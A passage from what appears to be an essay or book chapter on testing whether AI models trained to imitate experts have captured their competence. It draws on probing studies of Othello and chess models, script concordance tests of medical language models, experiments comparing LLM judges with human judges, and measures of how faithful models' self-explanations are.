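The version trained on people's games is more relevant to expertise. Li and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of one square at a time to see which squares affected the preferred move. In the version trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. Many more squares mattered in the version trained on people's games, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of example diagrams and the probes were less accurate at recovering the board from that version.

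### A simpler code for the same board

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). When they changed the labels from black, white and empty to "mine", "yours" and empty, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

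The labels matter so much because a linear probe can only add weighted numbers, and working out a disc's color from whose disc it is requires multiplication. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × t is +1. No weighted sum of m and t has the same sign as their product in all four cases.

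The simpler encoding was also easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since black and white seem the obvious labels to a person.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later worked out how much evidence these accuracies provide. He calculated a blind baseline, which he calls a floor, by training classifiers on which player had placed a disc on each square and how recently, without simulating any changes of colour. They classified 80% of squares correctly. The share of the possible improvement that a probe achieves is then

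$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{blind baseline}}{\text{best possible accuracy} - \text{blind baseline}}$$

The best possible accuracy is 1, because the moves determine the board. In Garg's tests, the linear black-and-white probe scored 0.745, below the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network calculated any colour changes. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe scored 0.986 against a baseline of 0.81, which gives a U of 0.92. Garg treats his accuracies as lower limits because he trained his probes on fewer positions than the earlier researchers did.

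His method weakens some other published findings. Probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the language model Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. A probe on a clone trained on doctors' notes could have the same problem. It might appear to find a hidden diagnosis of diabetes when the notes simply mention insulin.

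Testers can reduce this problem by trying the probe on a different kind of case. Garg cites probes that were trained to tell true comparisons of numbers from false ones, and then told true Spanish–English translations from false ones with 97% accuracy. A classifier trained only on the wording of the comparisons scored 49% on the translations, about the same as guessing.

### One board, many small rules

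Even the 99.6% probe doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often worked out the legal moves in earlier layers than the board, though we would expect the reverse. This was true even when they checked only the squares that made those moves legal. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use the board alongside some shortcut. A shortcut may work at that stage because most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal.

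*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on work from summer 2024, proposes that the network calculates even the state of the board by combining many local rules of thumb. Under one rule, if the latest move was on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, the network shifts its estimates of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the estimates.

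They also found that some neurons, the individual units of a layer, respond to patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and single neurons in three of the later layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains one short algorithm, but they thought a collection of separate rules was more likely.

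In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for these rules by using small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The researchers then switched off the neurons that responded to a chosen pattern. As a control, they switched off the same neurons in positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

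For the 48 squares outside the centre, this reduced the move's probability to below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the chosen pattern, compared with 8% of the control positions. The rules evidently matter, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the positions with the pattern, so the network must have other ways to find it. Singh, Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and mention work by Maar on mechanisms for changing discs' colours that don't follow simple rules.

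Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy at matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence that such models learn a picture of the board. The result doesn't settle how the models calculate that picture, which is the subject of the work on local rules, because a network can have a usable internal board and still fill it in piece by piece.

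Readers of the 2024 report also questioned whether piecemeal rules show that anything is missing. The obvious way to track the board is to update it after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to make many checks at once. A tidy algorithm adapted to run that way might look like a set of unrelated local checks.

A tester cares more about whether the rules give the right answers in new cases. Othello-GPT's rules still did so when Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the possible games from its training. Human experts may work in a similar way, since Bilalić and colleagues credited the strongest chess players with a large store of finely distinguished patterns. But a collection of rules can have gaps. Such gaps could explain the poor result of the inductive bias probe on Othello, although nobody has shown that they do.

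### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) examined the internals of a network trained to imitate human players. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as text. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest level of Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

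A linear probe of the larger network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then erased a piece from the network's internal board just before the network was about to move it, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The share of the network's moves that were legal on the edited board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edits had side effects, such as making the positions of other pawns less distinct, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

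The effect of an edit depends heavily on the layer. When Karvonen edited one layer of the smaller network at a time, the fifth worked best, with 85.5% of moves legal on the edited board. Editing the eighth and last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% without an edit. These results are compatible with Balogh and Jelasity's finding that the boards read from their chess models' last layer had little causal role.

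Karvonen also tested whether the network represents player skill, which is closer to expertise than the rules of chess are. His training games came from players of unequal strength, and a network can predict a player's next move better if it can estimate that player's skill. A probe separated players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

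To find out whether this estimate affects the moves, he averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding the difference to the activations raises the estimate of the players' skill, and subtracting it lowers the estimate. The larger network then played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest level in each condition, with draws counted as half a win.

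| Start of the game | Estimate lowered | No change | Estimate raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Lowering the estimate made the network play worse, but this is weak evidence by itself, because many kinds of damage would do the same. The improvement after raising it is more convincing, since random damage would be unlikely to help. In normal games the gain was small, and it may be exaggerated because Karvonen reports the best of several settings. But after random openings, the win rate rose by a factor of 2.6.

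He suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. The probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. If he is right, much of the network's failure in strange positions came from imitating weak players, and a tester who looked only at its moves would have underestimated how well it could play.

This could affect any clone trained on practitioners of mixed ability. A hospital's records, for example, include the work of both junior doctors and consultants. Given a badly written note, the clone may predict what a junior doctor would do, even though it has also learned what a consultant would do. Before deciding that the clone lacks a skill, the tester could raise the clone's internal estimate of the doctor's ability in the same way and repeat the test.

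Karvonen's result shows that the network can shift between stronger and weaker play, but not what it has learned about good moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, addresses that question more directly. It reports that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, internally represents the best future moves and depends on these representations in some positions. Looking ahead is part of chess skill, although Leela is not a clone of human players.

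### Explaining a pass and predicting a failure

Suppose the clone that works from photographs passes a test with high pressure and normal temperature. The tester still doesn't know whether it read the pressure gauge or noticed, say, a warning lamp. If editing its internal pressure reading opens the valve, and editing its internal record of the lamp does nothing, the tester can explain the pass by the clone's use of the gauge.

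The same probe can suggest where the clone will fail. If the internal reading follows the gauge up to 40 bar and then stops rising, we would expect errors in any decision that depends on higher pressures, so the tester can try those cases first. The 2024 report on Othello-GPT similarly suggests that the network's few illegal moves may come from rare positions that its rules handle badly, but leaves this for later work to check.

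These are leads for further testing. A successful edit shows that the network used a fact in the cases tested, but it may rely on something else in others, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in the game.

A failed probe proves even less. A tester who had only the 2022 results from linear probes for black and white pieces could have concluded that Othello-GPT had no accurate internal board. A nonlinear probe found one in the same study, but in other cases the encoding might be harder to guess.

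### When nobody can write the labels

To train a probe, someone has to label each case with the fact the probe should detect. A short program can do this for Othello or chess. But suppose the operator sometimes opens the valve early because the plant "sounds wrong", and can't describe the sound any further. A clone trained on recordings might have learned to recognise that sound, but the engineer has no labels to train a probe with.

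Karvonen's method partly avoids this problem. He sorted the games by the players' ratings, so he didn't have to define good chess. An engineer could similarly compare the clone's activations on cases from the best operators with those on cases from beginners. But the difference would include everything besides skill that separates the two groups. If beginners mostly work at night, the engineer might find a direction that distinguishes night from day.

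*From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of Othello-GPT, describes the sparse autoencoder, a tool that needs no labels. It breaks the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each corresponds to a single concept. Someone still has to look at the cases where a feature is active and recognise what they have in common. The operator is probably the best person for this, since she may recognise the sound in a set of recordings even though she can't describe it. If she recognises it, the engineer can edit that feature and see whether the clone still opens the valve early.

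## Does the model weigh evidence as experts do?

Testers can learn how a model reaches its conclusions without looking inside it. They can give the model and a group of experts the same evidence, without changing the rules of the task, and compare how much each piece affects the model's conclusions and the experts'.

Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung of a woman with sudden chest pain, then learns that she had a knee operation last week. The operation makes a clot more likely, because lying still after surgery raises the risk. A clone trained on doctors' notes could also suspect a clot while giving the operation no weight, if the notes often mention clots and sudden chest pain together. Both would name the same illness, so the tester has to ask how much the operation affected each diagnosis.

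### Scoring answers when experts disagree

Medical schools test this step with the script concordance test. The "scripts" are the organised knowledge of typical illnesses that doctors supposedly draw on. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, receives one new finding, and rates how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Some questions ask about a treatment instead of a diagnosis.

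No answer key exists. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and each answer earns credit in proportion to the number of panel members who chose it:

$$c_k = \frac{n_k}{\max_j n_j}$$

Here nₖ is the number of panel members who chose answer k, and the denominator is the count for the most popular answer. Suppose ten experts consider the knee operation. Six choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2.

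| Answer | Panel members who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 6 | 1.00 |
| +2 | 1 | 0.17 |

Experts don't score 100% on such a test, because they disagree with one another. A panel member picked at random would score 0.77 on this question on average. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports a real test on which 47 specialists averaged 76.7 out of 100. Residents (doctors training in the speciality) averaged 71.2, and medical students 51.6. The researchers had first cut the test from 90 questions to 70, which may have made the groups look more distinct than they are.

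*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) says that testers infer from a high score that someone makes the best use of the information. That inference is weaker for a model. A model trained on the writing of thousands of doctors is well placed to learn what doctors usually say, and it could use that to pick the panel's most popular answer every time. It would then score 100%, well above the experts themselves.

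Low scores are ambiguous too. Suppose every question divides the panel as the knee operation did, except that in half of them the finding counts against the diagnosis and six experts choose −1. A system that always answers 0 without reading the case scores 50%, while a model that always gets the direction right but picks the strongest answer each time scores 17%. Testers should therefore report how often the model gets the direction right separately from how often it exaggerates.

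### Language models take the test

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave ten language models 750 script concordance questions. The questions came from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, so the models are unlikely to have seen most of the answers. PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, gives the scores of five of the models.

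| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The study compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge of patients' care. The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several tests, but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All the models did much worse on these tests than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

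McCoy and colleagues found that the models chose the strongest answers too often and failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) reports that the models had particular trouble with red herrings, irrelevant details that experienced doctors quickly dismiss. The models instead tried to explain how these details fitted in.

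Giving weight to an irrelevant detail is an error in handling evidence, but choosing +2 where the panel chose +1 may be a smaller fault, because the scale doesn't define how large an increase counts as "much more likely". Doctors who trained together may share an understanding of the scale that a model lacks. If a model's score rises sharply after it sees how the panel answered a few questions, some of its earlier errors probably came from how it used the scale.

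The attending physicians may also have had an advantage. The questions came from several countries, and doctors in different countries don't always handle a case the same way. An attending physician probably trained in the same system as the panel that set the scores, while a model might follow American practice on a question from elsewhere.

PcMED Project's summary suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step might make it less flexible under uncertainty. The scores only partly support this. GPT-4o, which has no such training, beat three reasoning models, but o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest. The idea looked stronger in the earlier preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, where GPT-4o ranked first of only four models.

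*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested some newer models on an exam in prenatal diagnosis, which assessed clinical reasoning in a different format. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly, and the models' overall accuracy came close to expert level. But on questions built around a patient's history and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. This suggests the weakness persists in models newer than the 2025 ones, though the human comparison group appears to be very small, and another chief physician might have scored quite differently.

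### Following a diagnosis stage by stage

A script concordance question covers one step of a diagnosis. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whole cases. It presented 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, in stages to 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. At each stage the models answered questions, first about the differential diagnosis (the list of illnesses that could explain the symptoms), and later about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. A model that failed at one stage still received the information for the next.

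The models did best on final diagnoses and worst on differential diagnoses, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that over 90% of final diagnoses were correct. Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open and narrow them down, while models settle on a single answer too soon.

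The scoring rule explains some of this contrast, because an answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten possible illnesses and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so its failure rate is about 80%. The rule lowers scores much less for final diagnoses, which normally have one right answer. In the researchers' regression of accuracy, which seems to give partial credit, differential diagnoses score only about 21 points lower than final ones.

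The 21-point gap still needs explaining, but no doctors took the test, so it doesn't show that the models differ from doctors. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the study for human comparisons. As with the altered MedQA questions, nobody knows how practising doctors would have done, and many might also fail to reproduce the manual's exact list. The researchers also switched off the models' optional reasoning settings, so the models may be able to score higher.

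To reward models that do well at every stage, Rao and colleagues plotted the five scores on a five-sided radar chart and measured the area inside. For scores s₁ to s₅, in order around the chart, the result is

$$S = \frac{s_1 s_2 + s_2 s_3 + s_3 s_4 + s_4 s_5 + s_5 s_1}{5}$$

They say the area score separates the models better than ordinary accuracy does. The models' average accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and their area scores from 0.64 to 0.78. But multiplying scores spreads them out anyway. A model that scored 0.81 at every stage would have an area score of 0.66, and one that scored 0.90 would have 0.81. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The area score also depends on the arbitrary order of the stages. For example, two stages at 0.5 and three at 1 give 0.65 if the weak stages are next to each other and 0.60 if they aren't.

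In other studies, doctors took the same tests as the models and scored lower. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. TechTarget reports that o1-preview scored 48.4 percentage points higher on one task than physicians using conventional resources.

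In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critic writing as allenlimd objects to the study's best-known figure, a score of 89% for the model against 34% for physicians on questions about managing patients. The markers gave points for each of 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests, so a model that lists everything earns most of the points. The same list would fail under Rao's rule. Neither rule measures whether the model knows which items matter most.

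A third rule counts an answer as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere in the list. NEJM Journal Watch reports that by this measure Google's medical model AMIE beat board-certified clinicians on more than 300 published cases, although the clinicians had test results that AMIE didn't. This is good evidence that a model can produce a useful differential diagnosis, if AMIE and the clinicians could list the same number of illnesses.

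### An appeal before 31 judges

In law, researchers have compared how much weight models and experts give to particular facts. They vary two or more facts in a case and write a version for every combination, a design called a factorial experiment. Comparing decisions across the versions shows how much each fact matters and whether its effect depends on the others. A tester who changes one fact at a time can miss that dependence.

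Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in a war-crimes case. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Each judge saw one of four versions, which varied whether precedent (an earlier decision on the same legal point) supported the lower court and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant.

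Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. They could also compare the model with law students, who had taken part in the same experiment.

| Who decided | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | None detected | Large |
| Law students | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Little or none |

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, one who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

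Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' rates of upholding the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. With only 31 judges, the size of this difference is uncertain. If "45 percent" means percentage points and about half the judges saw each defendant, the 95% interval runs from roughly 14 to 76 points. The researchers could also have missed a 30-point effect of precedent on the judges' decisions.

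### An accident before 61 judges

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran's follow-up, gave GPT-5 a car-accident case from Klerman and Spamann's experiment in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide which state's law applied. They varied the court, the states where the accident happened and the parties lived, and which party was more sympathetic. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, that the law of the place of the accident governs, while others had to apply a flexible standard and find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

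The judges' decisions varied widely, and the law affected them weakly at best. GPT-5 followed the law every time. Posner and Saran write, in a passage of the paper quoted on Hacker News, that even judges who have a clear rule "make errors while GPT does not".

The comparison may make the judges look more erratic than they are. Their decisions came from 61 different people, while GPT-5's came from repeated runs of one model. A single judge might also decide the same case the same way every time. A fair comparison would set the variation among judges against the variation among many different models.

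The judges in this experiment also showed no sign of favouring the sympathetic party. Sympathy may therefore sway judges only in cases like the war-crimes appeal, or the small sample in that experiment may have led to an overestimate of its effect. A model that ignores sympathy would match the judges in this experiment but not in the war-crimes one.

### Did the judges err, or does the model lack judgement?

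If the judges made mistakes, departing from them counts in the models' favor. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, and a court that treats likeable defendants better is treating like cases differently. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a 2026 lecture by Posner, states that some of the human judges in the accident case made factual or legal errors.

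But the judges may also have been using a kind of judgement that the models lack. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's argument that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as students did. They argue that GPT-4o must therefore be the worse judge, unless we think students make better judges than professionals.

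The argument from students isn't very strong, because students may be worse than professionals at most of a judge's work and still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact. Experts can also apply an ingrained rule where it no longer fits, as some of the tax practitioners seem to have done when they read about a new case.

The accident study has evidence for both readings. In their 2021 working paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Random mistakes should go in both directions, so these awards look more like the result of a sense of what the injured person deserved. But in a 2023 summary of the experiment, they note that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to follow the old fixed rule instead. We would expect a judge who wanted discretion to welcome the standard, so this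 looks more like habit.

Researchers could ask other judges, who don't know how anyone decided, whether each departure from the law was justified. They could also vary how sympathetic a party is in a case where the law allows judges to consider sympathy, such as a sentencing. A good judge should respond to sympathy only in such cases.

### Reasons on paper

Comparing the reasons that the model and the experts give can be misleading, because experts' stated reasons may not match what affected their decisions. In the war-crimes appeal, the choice of defendant affected the judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, and didn't mention the defendant's character.

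In his lecture, Posner said that AI learns the "official story" of the law from judicial opinions, without access to what moved the judges. A model trained on opinions that stress precedent and never mention sympathy could learn to weigh precedent heavily and ignore sympathy, as GPT-4o did. It would then imitate the judges' stated reasons well but their decisions poorly.

A model's own explanations may also be unreliable. It can produce a convincing legal argument because it has learned what such arguments look like, while something else determines its decision. If its explanation cites the same three precedents as an expert's, that shows only that the two texts are similar. The tester has to find out whether the model's stated reasons describe how it decides before comparing them with an expert's.

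### Do the stated reasons predict anything?

Counterfactual simulatability is a way to check whether a model's explanations are accurate. An observer, either a person or another model, sees a case and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer an altered version of the case. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. Accurate explanations should improve the predictions. For example, if the model says that a patient probably has heart disease, mainly because of his age, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

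Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, G is 0.3.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Both cases in a pair usually came from real datasets and differed in at most two facts, which kept the altered cases plausible. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with G between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The models therefore seem to have some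 information about their own decisions that an outsider doesn't.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Some of the other failures may be due to chance, because each model answered each case only once, and a nearly undecided model could choose either option whatever its reasons.

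The result also depends on how the tester sets up the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used older models and yes-or-no questions, and found that explanations helped both people and observer models. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer model and 15 for a stronger one, and it varied with how the questions were altered. On one set of questions, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because it could decline to guess. Explanations may therefore have improved its score partly by making it answer more often.

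*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for behaviour in ordinary use. The researchers built a system that finds strange responses in real conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it, and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

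They then asked an observer model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some observers could use one of three tools for interpreting the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. In reasoning models, the team also found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the model's written reasoning.

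Training may help, since models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict how edits would affect their own answers improved on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. An earlier method by Hase and Potts gained 35 points when researchers planted a hint in the question, but only 2 points on more general questions. A good result with planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a medical model's explanations can be trusted on real patients.

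An explanation can also accurately describe a bad method. In the relief valve example, an observer could predict every decision of the temperature clone from the explanation that it opens the valve whenever the temperature is high. Accurate explanations are useful because the tester can show them to the operator, who would see at once that the clone is using the wrong gauge.

### Agreeing with experts and being right

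The experts' average may be wrong, but researchers sometimes use it as a standard when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a study that compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who each sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases. The researchers acknowledge that the correct sentences are unknown, but they treated the judges' average as a minimal standard. They found that the models came closer to it than the judges did, and suggested that models can sentence more accurately.

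A system that never reads the case could pass this test. Suppose five judges choose prison sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that gives every defendant 7 years differs by only 1, so it appears more accurate than the typical judge. To show that a model weighs the evidence well, researchers would need to test it on many cases that call for different sentences and check that its sentences rise and fall with the right facts.

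Disagreement among experts also limits how closely any model can match them. Epoch AI describes a benchmark that compares models' ratings of arguments with the average ratings of human experts. Several people rated some of the arguments independently, and the benchmark's developers estimated from their disagreements that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85. A model that scores 0.80 may therefore have almost no room left to improve.

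Sometimes the tester can check the weight of a finding directly, without a panel. If researchers have measured how often the finding occurs in people with and without an illness, then

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{illness})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no illness})}$$

Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people with an illness and 30% of people without it. A positive result triples the odds of illness. If the illness was 20% likely before the test, the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 43%. A model that gives 43% is right even if most of the panel says 80%, and a clone that has learned to give 80% has copied the panel's mistake.

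A model can also reach the right answer from different evidence than the expert uses. The operator of the relief valve reads the pressure gauge. A clone might calculate the pressure in a sealed vessel from the temperature and the amount of gas inside. A comparison of weights would show that this clone, like the temperature clone, ignores her main source of evidence. But if someone added gas, so that temperature no longer tracked pressure, this clone would still open the valve correctly and the temperature clone would not. The clone that calculates pressure would also do better than the operator if the gauge stuck, though it would fail if the vessel leaked and its figure for the amount of gas were out of date.

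## How should results from several tests be combined?

Suppose a clone of the relief valve operator responds correctly when an engineer changes the pressure, copes with a new vessel, and then does nothing when a gauge sticks. A score of two out of three doesn't tell the engineer much, because passing a test that most imitators would also pass is weak evidence of competence. She needs to know how likely each result is from a competent model and from an imitator. She then multiplies her prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities to get the odds that the clone has captured the operator's competence in the conditions tested.

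Suppose competent models pass a certain kind of test 90% of the time and imitators pass it 30% of the time. Suppose also that the engineer starts with even odds that a model is competent or an imitator.

| Results | Odds that the clone is competent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three passes on independent tests | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Three passes on tests that always give the same result | 3 to 1 | 75% |
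| One failure | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
| Two passes and one failure on independent tests | 9 to 7 | 56% |

Tests are independent here if imitators that pass one test are no more likely than other imitators to pass another, and the same is true among competent models. If three tests always give the same result, the second and third add no information to the first.

In this example, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, but only because competent models rarely fail. The pass rates of competent models and imitators are both easy to misjudge. A competent model can fail for reasons unrelated to the skill, and an imitator can pass because it is good at exams or has seen the questions.

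### When a competent model fails

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people who know a language well still make mistakes in it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should apply it to machines too. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to know that things fall, and drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

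Some image classifiers confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone and a colleague made people choose from similar lists, and the people picked the classifier's label more often than chance. A clone that can only output "open" or "shut" has a similar problem, because it can't report that the gauge looks broken.

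Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe several such obstacles for language models. A test may demand an extra ability, such as explicit judgment when researchers ask a model which of two sentences is more grammatical. Comparing the probabilities the model gives to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" often produces better results. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding formats lowered scores on four kinds of task, most of all for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A difficult format can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small clone and a large one.

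A model may also have too little computation to reach an answer it could work out step by step, or one process inside the network may interfere with another. Millière and Rathkopf cite networks that had learned a general method of addition but still did badly on new sums because answers they had memorised earlier interfered.

Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one comparison of how people and models handle nested sentences, only the people received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

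Sometimes the test itself is wrong. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles, including one where pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a model would fail those cases whatever it answered. The original researchers then looked only at puzzles with fewer than six pairs and reported that the models still failed early, so the error doesn't explain the whole result.

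The following checks can help to rule out these obstacles.

| Possible obstacle | Check |
|---|---|
| The format hides the answer | Ask for the same decision in another form |
| The case is too long to keep track of | Shorten it without removing relevant facts |
| The model misreads an input | Supply the true value directly |
| The model doesn't know what the tester wants | Give it the instructions and practice cases that people get |
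| The model has too little computation | Allow more steps before it answers |
| A habitual answer gets in the way | Remove that answer and test again |
| The answer key is wrong | Ask practitioners to take the altered test |

Excuses for a failed test are easy to invent, so the tester should remove the suspected obstacle and repeat the test. Researchers once suspected that chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone argues that this result makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. He draws a similar conclusion about an older type of image network that couldn't learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. People learned one such problem from six examples, but the best network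 still did no better than chance after a million.

If the obstacle stays in the test, the odds have to account for it. Suppose unfamiliar units on the gauge would cut a competent clone's pass rate from 90% to 50%, while imitators still pass 30% of the time. Starting from even odds, a failure then makes the odds that the clone is competent 5 to 7, or 42%, instead of 1 to 7.

Even a genuine failure may concern only part of a skill. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that failing a task implies the lack of a capacity only if such capacities are all-or-nothing. The clone's failure with the stuck gauge should therefore lower the engineer's confidence in how it handles faulty instruments more than in how it handles changes in pressure.

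### Exams written for people

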